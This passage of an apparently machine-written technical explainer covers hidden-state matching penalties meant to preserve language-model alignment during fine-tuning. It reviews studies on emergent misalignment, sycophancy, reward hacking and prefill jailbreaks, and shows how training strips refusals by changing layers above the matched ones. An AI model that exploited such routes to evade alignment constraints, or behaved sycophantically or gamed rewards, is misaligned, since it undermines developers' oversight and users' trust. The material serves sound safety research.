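# How training can get around penalties that match a model's hidden states to a frozen reference

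## What a representation-matching penalty does

A representation-matching penalty is a term that developers add to a neural network's training loss to limit how much the network changes internally while it learns something new. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the new training, runs both versions on the same texts, and penalizes the distance between the vectors they compute at intermediate layers. If the frozen copy is a language model that already behaves acceptably (for example, it declines to help with bomb-making and corrects users who are wrong), developers hope that keeping the new model's vectors similar will preserve that behavior. Engineers had long used such penalties to compress networks, and later to stop them forgetting, before researchers tried using them to preserve acceptable behavior.

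Training can change the model's behavior even while the distance between its hidden states and the reference's stays small. How this happens depends on exactly what the penalty measures.

### Hidden states and fine-tuning

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. A token's hidden state is the value of its vector after a given layer. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary,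 and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, changes a model's weights, the numbers inside its attention and MLP matrices, in small steps that lower the loss on the new data. This indirectly changes the hidden states, and it can do so on any text, including text quite unlike the fine-tuning data. Side effects are therefore hard to foresee. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns from narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts behaving harmfully in many other areas.

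Developers often train only part of the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used LoRA, which freezes the original matrices and trains small additions to them. They added these to both the attention and the MLP matrices. Switching the additions off restores the original model, so a second pass through the same network gives the reference hidden states with little extra memory.

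### The penalty itself

Write θ for the weights in training and θ₀ for the frozen weights of the reference model. The objective is then:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · Σₓ Σₗ Σₜ ‖hₗ,ₜ(x; θ) − hₗ,ₜ(x; θ₀)‖²

The first term is the ordinary task loss, or the negative of the reward in reinforcement learning. In the second term, hₗ,ₜ(x; θ) is the hidden state at layer l and token t when the model processes text x. The sums run over the anchor inputs x, the matched layers l and the tokens t, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of the distance relative to the first term. Some versions average instead of summing, so the same λ gives the penalty a different weight.

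Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the reference model computes (1, −1) while the trained model computes (1.3, −1.4). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), and its squared length is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.025, so a task loss of 1.2 becomes a total loss of 1.225. The penalty's gradient with respect to the state is 2λ times the difference, or (0.06, −0.08), and gradient descent on the penalty moves the state in the opposite direction, back toward the reference. The gradient grows in proportion to the distance between the two states. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the task loss alone determines the first step.

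### Anchoring states, outputs or weights

The more familiar anchor is an output KL penalty, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It constrains what the model would write on the anchor inputs but not the internal computation that produces it. Two models can agree on those inputs for different internal reasons and then differ on others, which is the main argument for constraining the intermediate steps as well. There is some evidence that closeness in outputs and closeness in hidden states are separate. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, toward chosen output tokens and another toward chosen hidden states. The first copy's hidden states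 drifted further from their targets, while the second copy's loss on the output tokens barely fell. Their output loss was not a KL term, and they compared states across two different prompts, so the result applies only partly to ordinary anchoring.

The toy example shows why the two measures can disagree. Suppose the two-number state is the final one, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the log-odds of the first token over the second are four times the first number plus three times the second. The reference state (1, −1) and the trained state (1.3, −1.4) then both give the first token a probability of 73%, so an output KL penalty would be zero, while the hidden-state penalty is 0.025. The state (1.4, −0.7) is just as far from the reference and gets the same hidden-state penalty, but it raises the probability to 97%. An exact match at the last layer would keep the outputs the same if the output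 matrix didn't change, but an approximate match doesn't guarantee this. Kaczér and colleagues also point out that a KL term is "agnostic to the type of behavior change" and so can interfere with a new task that the developer wants the model to learn, and plain squared distance between hidden states has the same problem.

The other alternative is to penalize the squared distance between the weights themselves, θ and θ₀. This needs no anchor inputs and applies to every text at once. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis* that small learning rates and short training runs work as an informal version of this penalty. But distance between weights is a poor guide to behavior. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* that it is trivial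 to construct two sets of weights that are far apart but give similar outputs in a given domain. The opposite failure, where a small change in weights causes a large change in behavior, matters more for alignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others which found that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight update than becoming misaligned in only one domain. If so, a weight penalty could favor general misalignment over the narrow kind.

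A hidden-state penalty lets the weights change as long as the computation on the anchor inputs stays the same. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on satellite photographs. The weights moved further under their hidden-state penalty than under the weight penalty, but the hidden states stayed closer to the original model's than with any other method they tried. But a hidden-state penalty, unlike a weight penalty, depends on the anchor inputs.

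### From compression to alignment

The idea comes from distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) used students that were thinner and deeper than their teachers, which were hard to train on outputs alone. It therefore added a first stage that trained the student's lower layers to predict a "hint", the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, usually the middle one. The loss was half the squared distance between the prediction and the hint. Because the student's vectors had fewer dimensions than the teacher's, a small trainable regressor mapped them to the teacher's size. A second stage then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. *FitNets* treated the hint as a form of regularization and warned that placing the guided layer deeper left the student less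 flexibility. That is a drawback when compressing a network, but it is roughly the effect wanted from a penalty that anchors a model to a reference.

Hidden-state matching then became a standard tool for compressing language models. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, used a cosine loss, which compares the directions of two vectors and requires them to have the same number of dimensions. Later methods added a linear projection between the two models' hidden states. *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) replaced both with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange a set of examples relative to one another and so works across vectors of different sizes. An anchor does not need to translate between different representations, because the trained model starts as an exact copy of its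 reference. Every coordinate has a counterpart, so it makes sense to subtract one hidden state directly from the other.

Representation matching was next used to reduce forgetting. Earlier work on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, had mostly kept a network's outputs or last-layer features near their old values. Mukhoti and colleagues instead matched hidden states at several depths, to keep a fine-tuned image model from losing its ability to recognize things outside the new task. In 2025 and 2026, three groups applied the idea to alignment, to keep models from forgetting good conduct. Their penalties differ enough that a result for one may not hold for the others.

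**LDIFS** (ℓ₂ distance in feature space), introduced by Mukhoti and colleagues, matches hidden states at selected layers on the fine-tuning data. The model therefore has to learn the new task on the same inputs where the penalty discourages changes to its hidden states. The original version joins the states from all the tokens at a matched layer into one long vector and scales it to length one, so that only its direction counts. Kaczér and colleagues adapted the method to language models as a defense against emergent misalignment, and their formula does not include this rescaling.

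*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven methods, including the **representation constraint**. The model trains on the task data as usual, while the penalty applies at every hidden layer to a separate, smaller set of alignment data. In one experiment, the task data was harmful medical advice and the alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. By design, nothing directly penalizes changes in the hidden states on medical questions, since the experiment tested whether a model could learn a narrow behavior without spreading it.

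**Activation consistency training (ACT)**, from Irpan and colleagues, matches hidden states across two versions of a prompt. A clean prompt might ask for the sum of 2 and 2 and offer two answers, while the wrapped version adds that the user likes the wrong one. The frozen initial model processes the clean prompt, the model in training processes the wrapped prompt, and the loss is the squared distance between their hidden states on the text that ends both prompts. Unlike an anchor, this loss is above zero from the first step, because it is meant to change how the model handles the wrapped prompt. ACT can therefore test whether changing hidden states changes behavior, but it is weaker evidence on whether keeping them the same preserves behavior when training on another task pushes the model to change.

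| Variant | Matched layers | Inputs and tokens | Distance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIFS for images (Mukhoti and colleagues) | Five points along the network | Fine-tuning images, all tokens | Squared, after scaling each layer to length one | 10 |
| LDIFS for language models (Kaczér and colleagues) | Every fifth layer | Fine-tuning texts, all tokens | Squared | 1 |
| Representation constraint (Azarbal and colleagues) | Every layer | Separate alignment data | Mean squared error | Several values |
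| ACT (Irpan and colleagues) | Every layer | Clean and wrapped prompts, shared ending | Squared, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.0001 |

The λ values in the last column are not comparable, because a sum over many tokens is far larger than an average over them, and distances between unit-length vectors are usually much smaller than distances between raw hidden states.

### Circumvention and slack

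A model's behavior can change even when a developer trains it with such a penalty. One explanation is circumvention, in which the hidden states the penalty covers stay close to the reference while the behavior changes by a route the penalty covers barely or not at all. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this. Gradient descent follows changes that lower the total loss, and the penalty doesn't discourage changes that add nothing to it.

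Behavior can also change because the penalty is slack, meaning too weak to affect training. Suppose the task loss falls by 1 for every unit that a hidden state moves away from the reference, up to a distance of 2, after which further movement gains nothing. A penalty of λ times the squared distance balances that gain at a distance of 1/(2λ). With λ = 10, the state stops at 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the balance point would be 5, but the task loss stops falling at 2, so the state moves the full 2 units, as it would with no penalty. This second penalty is slack, so a change in behavior under it is not evidence about whether hidden-state matching can work. A change in behavior while the first penalty held the state at 0.05 would be circumvention.

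The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger λ fixes slack, but it doesn't prevent changes that the penalty doesn't measure. The model's behavior alone doesn't show which problem occurred. For example, Kaczér and colleagues found that LDIFS hardly reduced emergent misalignment, and either problem could explain that result.

Four choices in the formula decide how much room a change has:

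- **Layers.** The penalty does not register what happens after the last matched layer. Between two matched layers the computation can also change, provided the states come back close to the reference by the next one.
- **Distance measure.** Squared distance charges the same for a move in any direction, so a short move in a direction on which the output depends heavily is cheap, as in the jump from 73% to 97%. CKA is looser still, because rotating or uniformly rescaling all the states costs nothing. Some related methods narrow the measure to the reading of a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as harmfulness in the hidden states.
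- **Inputs.** The penalty covers the anchor inputs and the token positions the developer picked. On all other text it acts only indirectly, through the weights that the two kinds of text share.
- **Strength.** Any finite λ permits some movement when the task pulls against it, and the stronger the pull, the further the states move before the two forces balance.

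## Deciding whether to rely on hidden-state matching

Based on current evidence, a developer who can maintain only one anchor should use an output KL penalty or mix well-chosen safe examples into the training data. Each has cut emergent misalignment by more than 90% in published experiments. Hidden-state matching has not produced a comparable reduction in language models, though perhaps nobody has applied it strongly enough to find out. The main reason to keep trying it is that it has worked with image models.

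### The record with image models

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of CLIP on ten image tasks. To measure how much each copy forgot about the other tasks, they trained linear classifiers on its features before and after fine-tuning and compared their accuracy on the other datasets. After ordinary training on photographs of house numbers, accuracy on eight other datasets fell by an average of 8.7 points. The fall was 2.1 points with a penalty on the weights and 0.3 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house numbers was between 96.5% and 97.5% in all three cases. After training on satellite photographs with LDIFS, accuracy on the other tasks rose by 1.3 points. LDIFS was computed only on satellite photographs in that case, but the hidden states also stayed close to the original model's on pictures of animals, vehicles and traffic signs.

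So matching can preserve the information in a model's hidden states, but it is less clear whether it preserves the model's behavior. The linear classifier was trained anew after each fine-tuning run, so it could pick up information that the model had kept but no longer used in the same way. A language model could likewise keep every feature it needs to recognize a dangerous request and still start complying with it. Harmful training data also pushes directly against the behavior an alignment anchor is meant to protect, whereas learning house numbers doesn't push a model toward misreading traffic signs.

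### The main comparison on language models

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, for one pass over a dataset of about 5,400 subtly harmful answers. They used four such datasets, covering insecure code and bad advice on law, medicine and security. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions outside those areas. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

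The evaluation also includes 30 held-out questions from the training area. A high rate of harmful answers to these questions counts as success, because the bad advice stands in for whatever narrow task a customer might want to teach. An ideal anchor would leave this in-domain rate unchanged and reduce the general rate to almost zero.

Both penalties used the training texts as anchor inputs. LDIFS matched every fifth layer with λ = 1, and the output KL penalty had λ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

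| Training data | General, no anchor | General, KL | General, LDIFS | In-domain, no anchor | In-domain, KL | In-domain, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

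LDIFS left general misalignment about as high as with no anchor, while the KL penalty reduced it to roughly 2% or less. Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For instance, the paper reports the KL result on legal advice twice at the same λ, once as 2.21% and once as 2.96%. Under LDIFS, the 1.5-point rise on legal advice and the 1.8-point fall on security advice could easily be noise, but the 23-point drop under KL is too large to be noise.

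Another reason not to rely on the exact rates is that they depend on the questions, the judge and the score thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The 24 questions here are only eight questions, each in three formats. Kaczér and colleagues repeated some of the scoring with the larger GPT-4o and found the same ranking of methods. But Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, with one deceiving users and another producing abuse, for example. LDIFS may therefore have changed the kind of misalignment without changing the overall rate.

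The KL penalty had a cost, which shows up in the in-domain columns. At λ = 0.1 the model learned much less of the narrow task, so part of the improvement may simply reflect less learning. The results on legal advice for five values of λ show the trade-off, again in percent:

| λ | KL, general | KL, in-domain | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 26.83 | 21.50 |
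| 0.03 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 26.00 | 21.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 26.89 | 20.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 25.33 | 22.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 26.75 | 22.03 |

With legal advice, no KL setting gave both a low general rate and a high in-domain one, but one setting, λ = 0.03, did with insecure code. It cut the general rate from 4.01% to 0.54%, while the in-domain rate stayed at 50%. KL can therefore separate the two kinds of behavior, at least on some data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, likewise found that adding a KL loss let a model learn the narrow bad behavior without the general one. But the separation may not last once the penalty is gone. Kaczér and colleagues cite related work in which a little further training without KL brought out the general misalignment.

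The drawback of the KL penalty was clearer on a harmless task, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols trade meanings, so that "4 + 2" might equal 8. On three versions of the task, ordinary fine-tuning reached accuracies of 30%, 34% and 38%, and LDIFS gave almost identical results. With the KL penalty the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, exactly as it had before training. The KL penalty doesn't block all new learning, though. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the KL-trained model scored 44.6%, against 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 39.5% for LDIFS. The swapped arithmetic is an extreme case because it requires answers that contradict what the reference model would write.

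### Slack or circumvention

LDIFS hindered neither the harm nor the learning, and raising λ a hundredfold produced no trend in either. The simplest explanation is that the penalty didn't constrain the model. The anchor inputs were the same texts the model was learning from, and a model can't start writing different answers to those texts without computing something different on them. If the penalty had held the matched layers in place, some tasks should have become harder to learn. For circumvention to explain the results, the model would have had to get around the penalty without learning any less well on four kinds of harmful data and on the swapped arithmetic. It could have done so by changing the layers after the last matched one, but that is a lot to learn in so few layers.

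The size of the penalty complicates this account. As written, the formula sums the squared distances over all tokens and matched layers. For a text of 200 tokens and five matched layers, moving each state by a squared distance of 1 gives a sum of 1,000, so even λ = 0.01 adds 10 to a task loss that is usually around 1 or 2. A penalty that large should dominate training, which makes circumvention a more serious possibility if the code follows the formula. If the code averages instead, the penalty would be far smaller and slack would be a plausible explanation.

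Comparing the distance between the model's hidden states and the reference's at the end of training, with and without the penalty, would largely settle whether training got around the penalty or the penalty was too weak. If the two distances were about equal, the penalty was too weak to constrain the hidden states. If the penalty made the distance much smaller but misalignment stayed at 25%, training got around it. Kaczér and colleagues don't report this distance, so their experiment doesn't show which happened. Mukhoti and colleagues plotted the distance throughout training and tried values of λ up to 100, but they used rescaled vectors, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. A larger λ might have made the language-model penalty strong enough to constrain the hidden states, or it might only have pushed the change into places the penalty doesn't measure.

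### Matching on separate alignment data

Azarbal and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their representation constraint. It matches hidden states at every layer instead of every fifth, but only on separate alignment data, so the constraint and the new learning don't compete on the same texts.

Hidden-state matching still wasn't the best defense against emergent misalignment. One experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family, on harmful medical advice and compared how much general alignment each method kept for a given amount of task learning. The best methods were a KL penalty on the alignment data and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. Results for each method varied little from run to run, so this ranking is fairly trustworthy.

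Their other experiment concerned sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. After training, the model also confirmed wrong answers, including ones about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. It did this even for questions it answered correctly when asked directly. For alignment data, they used examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

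In this experiment, both KL and the representation constraint looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes from each task update the part that would affect performance on the alignment data, performed best. But the results varied widely across six training runs, even with no anchor. The experiment justifies testing hidden-state matching further, but not preferring it to KL. The two studies also differ in model, dataset, layers and anchor inputs, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The category of alignment data also had a large effect.

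The two groups seem to disagree about mixing in safe examples. Azarbal and colleagues found that adding about 300 examples of good answers improved general alignment only when they gave those examples extra weight, which hurt performance on the task. Kaczér and colleagues added safe examples equal to 5% of the training data and cut general misalignment by 94% on average, while leaving the in-domain rate intact. The general rate fell to 0.79% on legal advice.

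Data quality probably explains much of the gap. The 300 examples came from a dataset of paired answers, and some of the preferred answers were good only by comparison with the alternative. The successful 5% were examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did, with refusals filtered out. KL seems to get more out of poor data because it trains the model to keep the reference's whole distribution over next tokens instead of imitating one particular answer. Developers can mix in safe examples if they have good ones, but they have more reason to use KL if they have only a few weak ones.

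### Matching outputs or hidden states across prompts

Matching hidden states can change behavior a great deal, whatever happened with LDIFS. The evidence comes from consistency training, which includes ACT and an output-side counterpart, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). BCT trains the model to give a wrapped prompt the same answer it gave to the clean one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in the original comparison by Irpan and colleagues. BCT protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its refusals, but ACT had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

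Later results differ more sharply. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests how often a misleading hint sways a model's reasoning, using kinds of hint absent from training. ACT cut the effect to 4% of its original size, and BCT cut it to 78%. On a standard set of sycophancy questions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the two methods lowered the score from 90% to 80% and 78%. In prefill attacks, an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. These attacks scored 0.44 against the untrained models, zero after BCT and 0.65 after ACT, so hidden-state matching left the models more vulnerable than before. One likely reason is that ACT matches states on the prompt but not on the answer, where this attack happens.

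These experiments show that matching hidden states by squared distance can affect behavior, although they included no task that worked against the matching. They also suggest that a single kind of test isn't enough to judge an anchor.

### The missing test

The direct test of circumvention would be to train a model under strong pressure, confirm that the penalty kept its hidden states close to the reference's on the anchor inputs, and check whether its behavior changed anyway. No one appears to have published such a test with full hidden-state matching.

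The nearest thing is the narrower penalty in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state into many features, to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control emergent misalignment. Strengthening one of these features made a healthy model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one, though for some features the effects were reversed. During fine-tuning on bad advice, the method penalized movement of these features in the harmful direction relative to a frozen copy of the model.

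This penalty clearly constrained training. When the training data was bad financial advice, a high setting reduced general misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A lower setting cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, while adding less than three percentage points of incoherence. Across the settings tested, the penalty also preserved more of the narrow task than output KL did for a similar gain in safety.

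Those results come from one pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze every layer after the penalized one, so training could get around the penalty without changing later layers. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could drive misalignment, and penalizing those too kept the rate lower. Training had most likely moved the behavior into directions that the original 20 features didn't cover.

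Full hidden-state matching penalizes every direction at a matched layer, so it would penalize this route too. Another of their experiments gives some reason for optimism. They took a model whose misalignment had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced its hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, with no increase in incoherent answers or refusals. This amounts to a perfect match at one layer on the texts where misalignment would appear. A penalty achieves only an approximate match, and only on the anchor inputs, so it is unclear how much behavior can still change under it.

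### Faults in the reference

Even an anchor that works perfectly keeps the model close to its reference, including the reference's faults. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the original model can carry over. The clearest experimental warning is *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in which Africa and Mani deliberately gave models specific faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT.

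ACT lowered reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, by 55.2 points on average, and emergent misalignment by 17.2 points. But it raised sycophancy by 18.8 points, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT also raised sycophancy, by 10 points on average, so the problem isn't specific to matching hidden states. The models in this experiment were sycophantic before consistency training began, often even in their responses to clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models that were mostly free of sycophancy, and the same method helped.

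Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of training a model to be consistent depends on how stable a fault is. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms, so on this account consistency training would strengthen sycophancy and reduce reward hacking. There is some support for this, as answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much on reward-hacking prompts as on sycophancy prompts. But it only partly explains the results, because they also found that merely retraining a model on its own answers could reduce the erratic faults.

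The result only partly carries over to ordinary anchoring. ACT's targets come from a different prompt, so it can make a fault worse than it was at the start. An ordinary anchor has no comparable mechanism for increasing sycophancy, but it can make sycophancy harder to remove. If the reference flatters users and a developer later trains the model to stop, the penalty will counteract that training on anchor inputs that elicit flattery.

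Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore advise correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing for new problems both before and after it. For an anchor, that means correcting the reference before freezing it.

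## Choosing the layers

Training can change any layer after the last matched one without affecting the penalty, so those layers can learn to turn the same hidden states into different answers. The safest design matches the final hidden state and keeps the output matrix frozen. Matching earlier layers as well has some value, but it can't make up for leaving the top layers unmatched.

### What an exact match guarantees

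A model can be split into two parts at layer L. The lower part, f, runs from the token vectors through layer L and turns a text x into a list of hidden states, one per token. The upper part, g, contains the remaining layers and the output matrix, and turns that list into next-token probabilities. The whole model is then g(f(x)). In a standard transformer, the upper part gets all its information about the text from the hidden states at layer L.

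If training changes f into f′ but leaves g unchanged, and the states on some text x still match exactly, then f′(x) = f(x). It follows that g(f′(x)) = g(f(x)), so the outputs on that text are identical. This is true however far the weights in the lower part moved, and even if the earlier layers now reach the same states by a different computation.

If training changes g into g′, the new output is g′(f(x)), which can differ from g(f(x)) even when the hidden states at layer L match. The penalty doesn't discourage this change because it depends only on f. Its gradient with respect to every weight above layer L is zero, however large λ is, so only the task loss trains those weights.

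The match has to hold at every token position, because attention in the upper layers lets the output at one token depend on the states of earlier tokens. It also has to hold for each text separately. A match on a prompt fixes the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but the probabilities for the second token depend on the prompt plus the first token, which is a longer text.

When a penalty covers several layers, matching the last one is what can guarantee unchanged outputs. If the states at layer 25 match the reference exactly and every layer above it is frozen, the outputs also match, even if the states at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 differ. An exact match at layer 5 guarantees this only if all the layers above layer 5 are frozen.

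The same guarantee would stop a model from learning anything new on its anchor inputs, so a strict anchor, unlike LDIFS, can't use the task's own training texts.

### A changed answer at zero penalty

A model with two linear layers shows how easily a trainable upper part can undo the effect of matching hidden states. Its input is a pair of numbers that describe a request, x = (2, 1). The first layer computes their sum and difference, so the hidden state is h = (3, 1). The second layer has readout weights w = (1, −1) and computes the score 3 − 1 = 2. The model declines the request if the score is positive and complies if it is negative, so the reference model declines.

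Now suppose the developer matches the hidden state and also freezes the first layer, which is the most favorable case for the penalty. The new training data rewards compliance, with a target score of −2 and a loss of half the squared error. The gradient with respect to w is the error times the hidden state, or 4 · (3, 1) = (12, 4). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to (−0.2, −1.4), and the score becomes −0.6 − 1.4 = −2. The model now complies, and the task loss is zero. The hidden state is still (3, 1), so the penalty is also zero for any λ.

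If the first layer were trainable, the task loss would move the hidden state too, at least for a while. But the total loss is lowest when both terms are zero, and changing only the readout achieves that. Raising λ would just shift more of the change to the readout.

An output KL penalty would detect this change. If the score is the log-odds of declining, the probability of declining drops from 88% to 12%, and the KL divergence from the reference is about 1.5.

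### What earlier matched layers add

In practice the states match only approximately. If the frozen upper part of the model can amplify a difference between hidden states by at most a factor K, a distance of d at the last matched layer can change the output scores by at most K · d. In the earlier two-number example, K is 5, the length of the weight vector (4, 3), so a distance of 0.5 can change the log-odds by up to 2.5. The state (1.4, −0.7) reached that limit, raising the first token's probability from 73% to 97%. In a real model K is hard to compute, and each layer above the match loosens the bound, which is another reason to match a late layer.

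Distances at earlier layers don't appear in this bound, but matching them can still help when the penalty covers only some of the tokens. Irpan and colleagues tested this before training anything. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its hidden states on the prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion. The unmodified model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time. Replacing the states at layer 20 raised this to 65%, and replacing them at every layer raised it to 86%.

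The split model suggests why one layer wasn't enough. Above layer 20, the prompt's states were the same as they would have been without the suggestion. But the test didn't overwrite the states of the answer's tokens, and below layer 20 those tokens could still attend to prompt states that carried the user's opinion. Overwriting every layer mostly prevented this. This is evidence for matching all layers when the penalty stops at the end of the prompt, but it comes from swapping states in a model that was already trained. ACT always averages over every layer, so Irpan and colleagues' training runs don't show whether penalizing all layers works better than penalizing one.

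Matching earlier layers also increases the penalty for changing the model early on, but the effect is uneven. Because the residual stream is a running total, a vector that one layer adds stays in the hidden states of all later layers unless something cancels it. Suppose a model has 32 layers, all matched with equal weight, and training changes one layer so that it adds an extra vector of squared length 0.25. The penalty is 7.25 if layer 4 adds the vector, because it counts at 29 layers, but only 0.25 if layer 32 adds it, because it counts once. This ignores how later layers react to the change, but it suggests that matching every layer equally penalizes new behavior least in the last layers. A developer can correct for this by giving the late layers more weight.

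Matching intermediate layers might also help preserve behavior on texts outside the anchor inputs, but the experiments on language models don't isolate this benefit, because each method matched one fixed set of layers.

### Where training can put a change

The danger of leaving a layer unmatched depends on how much behavior can change there. Freezing the lower layers is a good way to test this, because the hidden states where the frozen layers end then equal the reference's on every text, which is more than any penalty could achieve.

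Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran this test on six open chat models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing harmful requests. They then replaced its hidden states at one layer with the original model's, and looked for the shallowest layer at which this restored refusals. Next, they froze everything up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. With 100 harmful examples, refusals ended near zero on all six models, just as they had with nothing frozen, because training had changed the layers above the frozen part instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer at which the original states restored refusals moved from 15 to 27 or 28, out of 32.

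Training only the top one or two layers removed most refusals in four of the six models. The other two, both from the OLMo family, still refused between 33% and 96% of harmful requests.

This makes circumvention a more plausible explanation for the failure of LDIFS on language models. A penalty on every fifth layer can leave up to four unpenalized layers above the last matched one, and training can evidently remove a model's refusals by changing fewer layers than that. But refusal may be unusually easy to switch off. These runs don't show that emergent misalignment could be learned in so few layers, let alone arithmetic with swapped symbols.

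Constraining the lower layers can protect against a little accidental contamination, but not against strong training pressure. With the lower layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing after training on five or ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. Freezing also reduced the damage at 100 examples, where the share of answers that were neither explicit refusals nor rated unsafe rose from 7% to 30% across the six models. Two thirds of those answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

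Changing a model's behavior doesn't take many parameters either. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a result by Turner, Soligo and others in which a single rank-1 adapter caused emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest form of LoRA, changes the output of one weight matrix along a single fixed direction, by an amount that varies from token to token. If it writes to the residual stream above the last matched layer, it has no effect on the matching penalty.

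Rao and colleagues also warn that the effect depends heavily on superficial features of the data. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, and later bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again. Anyone comparing layers should therefore keep the training data the same, including the length of the answers.

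Making adapters smaller is not a defense. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code, general misalignment fell close to zero as adapter rank rose from 1 to 64, while the rate of insecure code went up. The paper attributes this to larger adapters having enough freedom to learn the narrow skill separately. The pattern also depended on model size, so it may not hold everywhere.

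When nothing constrains training, emergent misalignment seems to depend mostly on the middle of the model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with adapters in all 36 layers. They measured how far training shifted the hidden states along a misalignment direction, which is the average difference between the states for misaligned and aligned answers. The shift was largest at layer 23 in the medical and financial models, and at layer 35, by a small margin, in the sports model.

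Each layer of this model has an attention block with 16 heads, each of which brings in information separately. Haseeb and Tahir picked the five heads that contributed most to the shift, all in layers 17 to 22, and restored their original outputs while the model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

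| Training data | No heads restored | Five chosen heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
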